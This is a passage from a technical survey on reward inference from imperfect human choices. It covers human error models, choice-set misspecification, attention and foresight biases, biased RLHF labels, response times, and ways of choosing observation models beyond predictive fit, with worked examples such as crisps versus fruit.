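### A model that moves towards the truth

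The error bound of Hong and colleagues suggests that inferred rewards should improve as the human model does, and they tested this in three small gridworlds. The learner had to infer the value of a goal from the behaviour of a simulated person crossing a field of lava. The person could also stop early at a waypoint worth 1, and moves went astray 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, so they headed for the goal when the waypoint was the better choice. Others were short-sighted and stopped at the waypoint too readily. As either bias got weaker, the divergence between the person's choices and the model's fell, and so did the error in the inferred value.

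They then used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's position. Simulated players who misjudged the engine's power, or were still learning the game, gave similar results.

Ten real people also played. Hong and colleagues had placed the pad, so they knew the true reward as long as the players were trying to land on it. Players tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled play and treated it as the true human policy. They started the learner's model as a near-optimal player, then increased in stages the probability that it acted like the imitation policy. The reward error fell as the model approached the human policy, with no sign that a small remaining error in the model could ruin the estimate.

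This is good evidence that a better model of real people's mistakes can improve the inferred reward. But it doesn't test whether predictive fit picks the right model, for two reasons. First, Hong and colleagues calculated the divergence at the true reward, so they measured value-conditional accuracy rather than predictive fit. Second, their models all lay on one path that ended at the true model.

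The crisps example shows why the path matters. Suppose a model mixes plain Boltzmann choices with choices from the temptation model. As the weight on the temptation model rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the fitted gap between crisps and fruit improves steadily from −0.37 to −0.72 to the correct value of −1. The self-image model isn't on this path, and it fits perfectly but ranks the foods in the wrong order. Any comparison that ranks models by fit would have to include models like this one.

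### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she hasn't noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

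Suppose she would in fact value the cheap packet two units more than the flashy one. The robot assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta=1$ and initially gives equal probability to her preferring either packet by two units. After she buys the flashy packet once, the robot assigns an 88% probability to her preferring it, and after three such purchases, 99.8%. If it can fit a gap of any size, it will also predict her purchases almost perfectly.

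Freedman and colleagues simulated errors of this kind in four 20 × 20 gridworlds with lava and a goal. The human picked the best route from one set, while the robot assumed she had picked it from another. They classified the errors by how the two sets overlapped and by whether the best route was available to the human. They then measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than it would have if it had known her real options when learning from her choice.

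| Best route available to | Robot's set compared with the human's | Average regret | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Smaller | 0.04 | – |
| Both | Larger | −0.04 | – |
| Both | Partly overlapping | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| Robot's set only | Larger | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Robot's set only | Partly overlapping | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero in every row because the error usually wasn't large enough to change the robot's plan. The bottom row's average comes from a few trials with very high regret, and the worst of the 24 trials accounts for about half of it.

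In these disasters, the human's choice was the worst option in the robot's set. In one example, the human could choose only between two long routes through lava and took the slightly better one. The robot's set included that route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the one she had rejected. The robot concluded that she wanted a long journey with as much lava as possible, the opposite of the truth. When its set also contained the route she rejected, it had some evidence that she disliked lava, and its inference was much less extreme. (The shopper is an exception, because she rejected nothing.)

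Other errors do no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the human would make the same choice from either set and swapping the two sets gives an equally likely case. The robot's loss in one case then equals its gain in the swapped case, which is why the averages in the first two rows are equal and opposite.

In practice, the two kinds of error probably aren't equally common. A robot that can see every packet on the shelf will assume people considered options they overlooked far more often than it will miss options they did consider. The paper's one realistic example is an error of the first kind. The human considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot thought she had rejected one that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The regret was 0.67. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should lean towards assuming a large set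 of options, which makes the worst cases less likely, but doing so wouldn't have helped in the lava example or with the peanuts.

### Drivers who overlook things

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models inattention directly. In its simulations, a driver first decides which objects to keep in mind and then plans as if the others weren't there. Keeping each object in mind takes one unit of effort, and a bias can make some kinds of object easier or harder to notice.

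One driver has a bias of −10 against noticing ice. Keeping a patch of ice in mind carries a total penalty of 11 units, so the driver usually does it only if it improves the expected result by more than 11. Driving on ice carries no penalty itself, but it makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time, and hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100. In one scenario, this driver crosses the first patch of ice and avoids the second, while a driver with a bias of −100 crosses both.

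Banerjee and colleagues asked whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain such behaviour with an unusual reward instead of limited attention. They generated 100 drives by a driver with the weaker bias and gave the standard method the true rewards for cones, parked cars and the goal. Even though it could add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust two kinds of noise and the discount factor, it fitted the drives substantially worse than the attention model. The driver had crossed two patches of ice between cones about equally often, but the fitted policy mostly used the first, moved more erratically, and sometimes never reached the goal.

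In this case, poor fit correctly signals a wrong model. Any inferred bonus for driving on ice would be an error, since the driver got none. But the attention model had an unusual advantage because it had generated the data. It was also given the reward and inferred only the biases, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would recover an unknown reward.

Even with the reward known, some biases were hard to infer. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, with 125 drives each, and recovered their biases about ice and cones well but their bias about parked cars poorly. A crash lowers the reward so much that nearly every driver pays attention to parked cars, whatever their bias. In a more realistic simulator based on recorded traffic, they recovered three other attention biases of simulated drivers from 80 short drives per driver, about 12 minutes of data.

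### How far ahead people look

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used data from real people playing games. In one game, 52 participants crossed busy roads on foot, and in another, 47 overtook cars on a motorway. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. Kim and colleagues instead trained several planners that shared a reward, each counting a different number of steps explicitly. Another network learned how to mix the planners in each situation.

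They compared the result with several alternatives on held-out episodes. Each game had five possible actions, so guessing uniformly at random would give a log loss of 1.61 and an accuracy of 20%.

| Method | Learns a reward | Log loss, crossing | Accuracy, crossing | Log loss, driving | Accuracy, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation network | No | 0.95 | 69% | 0.62 | 79% |
| Rule based on time to collision | No | 1.17 | 49% | 0.67 | 79% |
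| Foresight varies by situation | Yes | 1.58 | 65% | 1.51 | 72% |
| Foresight fixed within an episode | Yes | 1.66 | 62% | 1.74 | 68% |
| One planning depth | Yes | 2.11 | 61% | 2.68 | 65% |
| Standard method | Yes | 15.67 | 55% | 4.42 | 63% |

A value learner that chose a model by predictive fit alone would pick the imitation network, which doesn't infer a reward. Among the methods that do, the one that varied foresight by situation predicted best, but its log loss was only slightly better than guessing because many of its confident predictions were wrong. Using a single planning depth for all situations achieved most of the improvement over the standard method. In the crossing game, it cut the log loss from 15.67 to 2.11.

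The rewards changed much less than the predictions. For each participant, Kim and colleagues correlated the rewards inferred by the standard method with those inferred by their own method. The average correlation was about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for driving. When they reran their own method with different random seeds, the correlations between runs were about 0.80 and 0.87. Replacing the planning assumption reduced the log loss in the crossing game by 90%, but it changed the rewards only slightly more than rerunning the same method did.

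Both sets of rewards might be roughly right, or might share an error. Nobody can tell which from these data, because the participants' true rewards are unknown, as they are in studies of insurance choices. Kim and colleagues don't claim to have found the true reward, and they don't apply the inferred one to environments with different dynamics. However, the inferred rewards don't just restate behaviour. In the crossing game, they favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten types of situation the researchers examined, while participants waited more often in six.

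Questionnaires gave some evidence about foresight from outside the game. Participants whose inferred planning depth varied more had lower anxiety scores, with a correlation of −0.30, but this weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant when Kim and colleagues controlled for performance in the game. Even a reliable link to a trait such as anxiety would support the account of planning more than the inferred reward.

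### Labels that mostly favour the wrong answer

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's comparisons of pairs of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model usually assumes Boltzmann rationality with the same $\beta$ for every comparison. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gave each comparison its own $\beta$.

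The experiments used questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, such as the Linda problem. When told that Linda studied philosophy and cares about social justice, most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Each comparison paired the correct answer with a tempting wrong one, and the simulated human labels favoured the wrong answer three times out of four.

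A second language model estimated the probability $D$ that the chosen answer reflected a bias, which determined the comparison's rationality constant:

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\tau-D)}}$$

Here $\tau$ is a threshold, and $k$ controls how sharply $\beta$ falls once $D$ passes it. A suspicious label gets a $\beta$ near 0, so it has little effect on the reward.

On the larger of the two datasets, the language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training, about 1.7% after training with a fixed $\beta$, and 67.6% after training with the varying $\beta$. When the simulated labels favoured the wrong answer five times out of six, the model trained with the varying $\beta$ still answered correctly 53.5% of the time.

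No fixed $\beta$ could have worked, because changing it only rescales the inferred reward. With $\beta=1$, the reward that best fits the labels puts the wrong answer ahead by log 3, or 1.10 units. A $\beta$ that varies between labels can reverse the order. The wrong answer has three times as many labels, so the correct answer comes out ahead if the $\beta$ on its labels is more than three times the $\beta$ on the wrong answer's labels. With 0.9 for the correct answer's labels and 0.1 for the wrong answer's, the correct answer leads by about 1.7 units.

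The better reward in this example is a worse guide to the labels. With a fixed $\beta$ of 1, the model expects the wrong answer 75% of the time, which is exactly right, and its log loss is 0.56. Someone who used the corrected reward to predict labels in the same way would expect the wrong answer only 16% of the time and get a log loss of 1.43, twice as bad as a coin toss. (The varying $\beta$ doesn't define a proper observation model, since it depends on which answer the person chose. Here it gives probabilities of 82% and 46% to the two possible choices, which add up to more than 1.)

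The second language model, which acted as a judge, provided the information that reversed the order. For the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, the rate of correct answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with training on a fixed $\beta$. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, the rate was at most one point higher. Horter and colleagues also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find types where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts for those types.

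The experiment used questions with correct answers, so it shows that outside knowledge can correct for biased labels in a reward model, but not that a judge could tell which of someone's tastes are biases. Horter and colleagues recognise that letting a language model overrule what people say risks paternalism, but they defend doing so where decades of experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

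### People who are still learning

A person may also choose badly because they don't yet know what they like. Someone new to a film service might try several genres before settling on thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove what an observer can infer in such cases.

The first kind of learner eventually does almost as well, on average, as someone who knew the best option from the start. The observer can find that option by assuming it is whatever the learner chose most recently. If the learner's choices have earned 10 units less in total than always choosing the best option would have, the observer's guesses will fall short by at most 11. But no method can reliably recover how much better the best option is than the others. For example, a viewer who ends up watching only thrillers might like them much more than comedies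 or only slightly more.

The second kind of learner makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on their current estimate of the rewards, and the estimate approaches the truth over time. If the observer knows $\beta$ and the total of the rewards, it can recover the size of each reward from how often the learner chose each option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method can also guarantee accurate choice probabilities for this kind of learner.

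Suppose a viewer likes thrillers one unit more than comedies but picks at random for the first 20 films. After 100 films, she has chosen thrillers about 68% of the time, and a plain Boltzmann model infers a gap of 0.78. After 1,000 films, it infers 0.98. The early error would be hard to notice on a benchmark because the model that infers 0.78 understates her preference by more than a fifth, yet its log loss on her later choices is only about 0.005 above the minimum.

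### Do the two rankings agree?

A direct test would fit several imperfect models to the same choices, then rank them separately by held-out log loss and by the error in their inferred rewards. None of these studies reports both rankings.

| Study | Measure of predictive fit | Measure of reward recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | None | Probability given to the true reward |
| Hong and colleagues | Divergence at the true reward only | Error in the reward parameter |
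| Freedman and colleagues | None | Regret from the robot's plan |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Log likelihood of simulated drives | None, as the attention model takes the reward as known |
| Kim and colleagues | Held-out log loss and accuracy | None, as the true reward is unknown |
| Horter and colleagues | None for the labels | Rate of correct answers |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | None | Proofs about several kinds of reward error |

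Two of the experiments on identifiability come closer to testing whether the model that best predicts human choices also best recovers the rewards behind them. In Knox and colleagues' delivery task, the rankings by prediction and by reward recovery agreed, but there were only two models, and both had a fixed account of how rewards produce comparisons.

In Shah and colleagues' simulations, the rankings usually agreed for the two networks with fixed assumptions about planning, but not when the comparison also included the method that learned the planner and the rewards together without further restrictions.

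## Choosing an observation model by more than predictive fit

Nobody can calculate an observation model's value-conditional accuracy for a real person whose values are unknown, but several other checks can partly substitute for it. Each check detects particular faults, and a model that passes most of them can still get values wrong.

### Parameter recovery

Before fitting a model to real choices, a modeller can try it on artificial ones:

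1. Pick some values and biases, and use the model to simulate choices from them.
2. Infer the values from the simulated choices alone, with the method intended for real people.
3. Compare the inferred values with the ones picked in step 1, and repeat with many other starting values.

A method that fails this test would also fail on real people, even if the model described them perfectly. The test reveals parameters that can offset each other and shows how much data the method needs. For example, if someone prefers fruit to crisps by one unit and chooses according to Boltzmann rationality with $\beta=1$, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.5 after 20 choices and 0.1 after 500.

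Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, using simulated people who decide which of two patients should get a kidney. One of them gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with dependents, and a point to each patient who has waited more than six years. He then adds random noise to the difference in points and picks whoever is ahead. The paper's model recovered both thresholds from his choices and predicted 76% of held-out choices. Logistic regression can't represent a threshold, because it makes each feature count in proportion to its size, but it still predicted 74%, so a benchmark would barely separate the two models.

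Successful recovery shows that a model's parameters can be recovered from data the model generated, but not that people choose the way the model assumes. In the crisps-and-fruit example, suppose a modeller simulates choices from the temptation model and from the self-image model, then fits both models to each set of choices. The numbers are the utility of crisps minus the utility of fruit.

| Source of the choices | True gap | Gap inferred by temptation model | Gap inferred by self-image model |
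|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation model | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Self-image model | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Each model recovers the gap exactly when fitted to its own simulations, but gets the direction of the gap wrong when fitted to the other model's. Both would pass the usual test, which fits each model only to its own simulations.

A more cautious modeller might include both temptation and self-image. The model then has three unknowns (the gap, the temptation and the bonus for fruit) but only two choice rates to determine them, so any gap from −1 to +1 fits and recovery fails. Selecting models by recovery alone would therefore mean rejecting the combined model and keeping one of the simple ones, which pass only because each assumes the other influence doesn't exist. Fitting each rival to the other's simulations, as in the table, is a better use of the method. It takes little extra work and shows how wrong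 the inferred values would be if the rival were true.

### Black boxes as diagnostics

A structured model's log loss is hard to judge on its own because nobody knows how much of the remaining error is noise. A black-box predictor trained on the same choices gives a rough estimate of the lowest achievable loss. If it does clearly better, the choices contain a pattern that the structured model leaves out. The modeller can then find the situations where the two disagree most, add a mechanism that might explain the difference, refit, and repeat until the gap is small.

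Binz and colleagues did this when they used Centaur to revise a rule for choosing between products. The approach has also been important in research on risky choice. According to Cousins and colleagues, Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to implement and test cognitive models of choices between gambles, a method that shows how well various theories fit but does not provide a way to learn an individual's decision process.

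In the crisps example, a network with enough data would have a log loss 0.094 lower than the plain Boltzmann model's. The improvement averages 0.21 for choices made with the food at hand and 0.04 for advance orders. The Boltzmann model fits advance orders better only because they make up 70% of the data. If 70% of the choices were made with the food at hand instead, the two figures would swap. The split is good evidence that the situations differ, but we can't use it to tell whether the mistake occurs when she can see the food or when she orders in advance.

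Adding either a temptation towards crisps or a self-image bonus for fruit closes the gap, so the modeller can't use the network to choose between the two explanations.

The diagnostic also depends on having a good black box. In two studies of real people's kidney decisions, Cousins and colleagues found that a neural network predicted 89% and 86% of held-out choices, while logistic regression predicted 90% and 89%. The network was trained on only one person's choices at a time, which probably wasn't enough data. A structured model that matched the network could therefore still miss a great deal.

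### Information missing from the record

Even an excellent predictor can't find a pattern that depends on something nobody recorded. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give the example of doctors who always give Treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, a standard method may conclude that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. Another explanation is that the doctors are always right. A black box and a model of error-prone doctors would both predict B with 75% probability, so comparing their predictions wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

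The best remedy is to record what people could see when they chose. A record of what was visible on the shelf might have stopped Freedman and colleagues' robot from inferring that a shopper likes expensive peanuts, although she could still have overlooked a packet in plain view. For data that already exist, Benac and colleagues estimate how much information may be missing:

1. Fit one reward function to all the recorded cases.
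2. Freeze it, then search for small adjustments to the reward in each case that would make the person's actions look close to optimal.
3. Use the average size of the adjustments as a measure of how much relevant information the record may lack.

In a test on simulated routes where hidden facts determined which way to turn, the average adjustment was 1.2 when one fact controlled one turn, 1.1 when one fact controlled two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts controlled two turns. The adjustment therefore tracked the amount of hidden information better than the number of puzzling decisions.

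Benac and colleagues then used intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. When they included only the time of each decision, the average adjustment was 13.66. Adding variables that barely predict treatment left it at 13.56, but using all the recorded variables reduced it to 5.63. This suggests the measure responds to relevant information and not just to the number of variables.

With all the variables included, the adjustments raised the share of treatments the model matched from 63% to 89%. This increase is weak support for the method, because the method fits each patient's adjustment to that patient's own treatments. The method also assumes that clinicians act almost optimally, so it attributes every departure from the shared reward to missing information. The remaining 5.63 could reflect things clinicians noticed at the bedside, but also mistakes or disagreements about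 what to aim for.

### Response times

How long someone takes to choose is cheap to record, and it contains information that the choice doesn't. The standard account in psychology is the *drift-diffusion model*. A person comparing two options builds up evidence, which starts at zero and moves up and down at random while drifting on average towards the better option. They choose the first option when the evidence reaches a boundary $b$, and the second when it reaches $-b$. The drift $v$ is the difference in utility between the options, and a higher boundary means a more cautious person. The probability $P$ of choosing the first option and the average time taken are

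$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{b}{v}(2P-1)$$

The first formula is Boltzmann rationality with $2b$ in place of $\beta$. We can therefore infer only the product of $b$ and $v$ from choices alone, but response times can help to separate them. Suppose Ann chooses fruit over crisps 73% of the time and Ben does so 95% of the time. If Ann has a boundary of 1 and a drift of 0.5, she takes 0.92 seconds on average. Ben takes 0.60 seconds on average if he cares three times as much as Ann and is equally cautious, but 5.4 seconds if he cares as much as she does and is three times as cautious.

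This comparison assumes the evidence is equally noisy for both of them. Dividing the noise, drift and boundary by the same number doesn't change the predicted choices or response times, so Ben might be quick because he cares a lot or because he has a clearer view of what he wants.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to estimate average utility in a group of people with different tastes. Suppose everyone has a boundary of 1. Three quarters of the group mildly prefer option X, with a drift of 0.5, and the rest strongly prefer Y, with a drift of −2. Then 55% of choices are for X, and a Boltzmann model fitted to them infers an average gap of 0.11 in favour of X. The true average is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 2 = −0.125, in favour of Y. The people who strongly prefer Y also decide about twice as fast, which the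 choices alone don't show.

Echenique and colleagues' estimator counts each choice as positive or negative and gives quick choices more weight. With a boundary of 1, a choice made after 0.1 seconds has a weight of about 9, compared with 1 after half a second and 0.16 after a full second. They prove that the average of these signed weights equals the average utility difference in expectation, whatever the mix of tastes. The estimator works even if everyone is anonymous and answers only once. When the boundary is unknown, they estimate it from the response times, relying most on the fastest, which depend mainly on how much evidence a choice requires.

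They also tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They first estimated each person's preferences separately and averaged the results, then tried to recover the direction of that average from anonymous samples. With 5,000 choices, using response times modestly reduced the error, from between 6 and 7 degrees to about 4. Because the target was itself estimated from choices, the test shows how well the method works on anonymous data, not whether it finds what people value.

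The theory assumes that everyone shares the same boundary and that drift is the difference in utility. The second assumption is a problem when the person choosing has a bias. When the woman in the canteen can see the crisps, both the temptation model and the self-image model imply an effective gap of +1, and therefore the same response times. To tell them apart, a modeller would need a more detailed theory, such as one in which temptation is strongest in the first second and then fades.

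### Choosing the environment

A learner can also collect more informative choices by changing the situation. Take the woman who can ride the bus to work or walk to the park. Her choices fit both the original rewards, in which the walk itself is worth −1, and the shaped rewards, in which it is worth 4. Suppose the park closes, so the walk no longer leads to the river or the café.

| Situation | Chance of walking, original rewards | Chance of walking, shaped rewards |
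|---|---|---|
| Park open | 73% | 73% |
| Park closed | 27% | 98% |

A few days with the park closed would be far more useful than years with it open.

Villin and colleagues turn this into a procedure. Their learner first observes an expert in each environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In one test, the learner could choose among 100 mazes with rewards at three goals. A version that skipped the first stage did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100.

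This version often picked unsolvable mazes. With every goal blocked, the expert wandered at random, which showed that no ordinary square was worth more than another. The closed park is useful for the same reason.

Observing an expert in varied environments also helps a learner in new ones. In another test, Villin and colleagues used ten very different environments for training and 1,000 unseen ones for testing. When the learner selected carefully among the ten, its worst loss in the new environments was about a third lower than when it took them in turn, and about half as large as when it watched the expert in only one. Careful selection made no difference when the training environments all gave the same information about the reward.

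The experts were simulated and chose exactly as the learner assumed. A real commuter might keep walking to the closed park out of habit, and the learner would then conclude that she enjoys the walk. The procedure reduces uncertainty about rewards under an assumed model, so a modeller who is unsure which model is right should instead look for a situation where the models make different predictions, such as the canteen's private orders.

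### Using several models at once

A learner doesn't have to pick one model. It can give each model $M$ a probability in proportion to its prior probability and how well it predicted the data:

$$P(M\mid\text{data})\propto P(M)\,P(\text{data}\mid M)$$

It can then average the inferred values, weighted by these probabilities. Abels and colleagues do something similar within a single family of models, averaging over all the plausible settings for noise, discounting and planning. Their estimate of what a player wants therefore reflects uncertainty about the player's errors.

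Averaging over models quickly reduces the weight of those that predict badly. The plain Boltzmann model of the woman in the canteen has a log loss 0.094 higher per choice than the temptation model's, so after 100 choices its odds against the temptation model have fallen by a factor of about 12,000. But the temptation and self-image models agree on the probability of every choice, so their relative odds never change. If they start equally likely, the average gap in value between crisps and fruit stays at zero, and the learner treats her as indifferent between them, although neither model implies that she is.

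With a lot of data, averaging can also put too much weight on one model. For Drichoutis and Lusk's students, two rank-dependent models gave values of €1.23 and €0.10 for the same long shot, and their log losses differed by only 0.004 per choice. Over 1,680 choices, that difference gives odds of roughly 800 to 1 for the better-fitting model, if the choices count as independent evidence. The average would almost ignore the lower value, even though the other model's lead could easily come from a minor assumption about noise.

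A more cautious approach is to keep every model that fits nearly as well as the best and report the range of values they imply. An adviser could recommend the long shot at 5 cents and advise against it at €1.50, because both models imply the same advice at those prices. At 60 cents they imply different advice, so the adviser could leave the decision to the student or ask her to choose between the long shot and a certain 60 cents. Her answer would help show which model is closer to how she chooses.

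The same approach can combine evidence from different settings. Abels and colleagues gave three language models standard questions about dividing money, with no instructions about what to value. The answers implied that a partner's payoff mattered about as much as the model's own, but choices in strategic games implied that it hardly mattered at all. The estimated weight on inequality was almost zero in both settings. These results give reason to treat the low weight on inequality as fairly robust and the level of altruism as unsettled.

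How much the models agree depends on which ones are on the list. If the list included Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational planner, which does the opposite of what the person wants, the models would agree on almost nothing. Leaving that planner out is reasonable, but doing so is a normative assumption that averaging cannot test. The cut-off for fitting "nearly as well" also requires judgement, and a stricter cut-off would make the range look narrower than it should.

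### Models built to resemble human thinking

Another way to shorten the list is to require models to resemble how people think. Cousins and colleagues propose this for AI systems that act on people's preferences, especially in areas like healthcare, where people may want to check the reasoning. They cite interviews in which people described how they would allocate kidneys. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but ignored how many, and some just counted the features favouring each patient.

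Their model has two stages. A person first simplifies each feature of an option, then combines the results to compare the options. In the basic version, the probability of choosing patient A over patient B is

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\sigma\!\left(\sum_i\left[h_i(A_i)-h_i(B_i)\right]\right)$$

where $A_i$ is the value of feature $i$ for patient A, $h_i$ is the learned rule for simplifying it, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. If $\sigma$ is the logistic function, this is Boltzmann rationality with a utility that the model learns feature by feature. A fuller version lets the rule for one feature depend on another.

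Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a few axioms. One says that the order of the two options doesn't matter, and another says that the choice probabilities for A against B and B against C determine the probability for A against C. Most of the restriction on choices comes from the axioms rather than from the two-stage form. If the options can be listed and we assume only that order doesn't matter, any pattern of choices fits a two-stage form. The proof gives each option a different power of two as its score, so the difference between two scores identifies the pair, and the second stage can then assign that pair any probability.

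They tested the model on five simulated decision-makers and on people, 15 in one study and 40 in another, with a separate fit for each person. The table shows the percentage of held-out choices predicted correctly.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| Logistic regression | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| Neural network | 89 | 86 | 87 |
| Random forest | 86 | 85 | 87 |
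| Decision tree | 83 | 79 | 82 |

It is encouraging that the more interpretable model is no less accurate here. For real people, though, it only ties with logistic regression or leads by one percentage point, and accuracy varied by more than that between participants. Its lead is bigger on simulated choices, but the simulated decision-makers were built to use the shortcuts that the model can represent. We can't tell from these results whether the 55 real participants thought in two stages.

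Even if they did, a value learner would have to decide what the simplifications mean. One participant gave much more weight to the difference between no dependents and one than to the difference between one and two. The fitted model is the same whether this reflects a considered view that any dependent child gives a patient a strong claim or a shortcut that saves the effort of weighing numbers. If it is a shortcut, the participant might want an AI system to count the children properly.

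The axioms are also normative. If someone tends to pick the patient listed first, the model can't represent this tendency and treats it as noise. Most people would agree that the order of the list shouldn't decide who gets a kidney. Cousins and colleagues say their axioms describe an ideal process, and they ask whether ruling out departures from it aligns an AI system with how people actually decide or with an idealised version of how they decide.

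### Matching the criterion to the purpose

How much these checks matter depends on what the model is for.

| Purpose | Main criterion | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast choices in familiar conditions | Log loss on held-out choices | Hold out the kind of people or situations the forecast is about |
| Predict the effect of a change | Accuracy on earlier changes or experiments of the same kind | Reasons to expect structural invariance under this change |
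| Infer values | Recovery of known values, plus outside evidence for the assumed biases | Whether rival models that fit as well recommend the same action |

Fit is still a minimum requirement for the last of these purposes, because a model that fits badly predicts badly even when given the person's true values. Checking fit requires only the choices and a good predictor, unlike most of the other checks.

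A strict minimum for predictive fit will sometimes exclude a model that happens to give the right answer, as plain Boltzmann did about fruit and crisps. But plain Boltzmann's poor fit was a sign that its answer depended on the mix of choices in the data.

The minimum shouldn't require a model to match the best predictor, though. Part of the gap may come from habits such as repeating choices, as it seems to with Centaur, and a value learner can often add a term for repetition without changing the inferred values much. A gap deserves more attention if different plausible ways of closing it would lead the learner to do different things for the person, as they would in the canteen.
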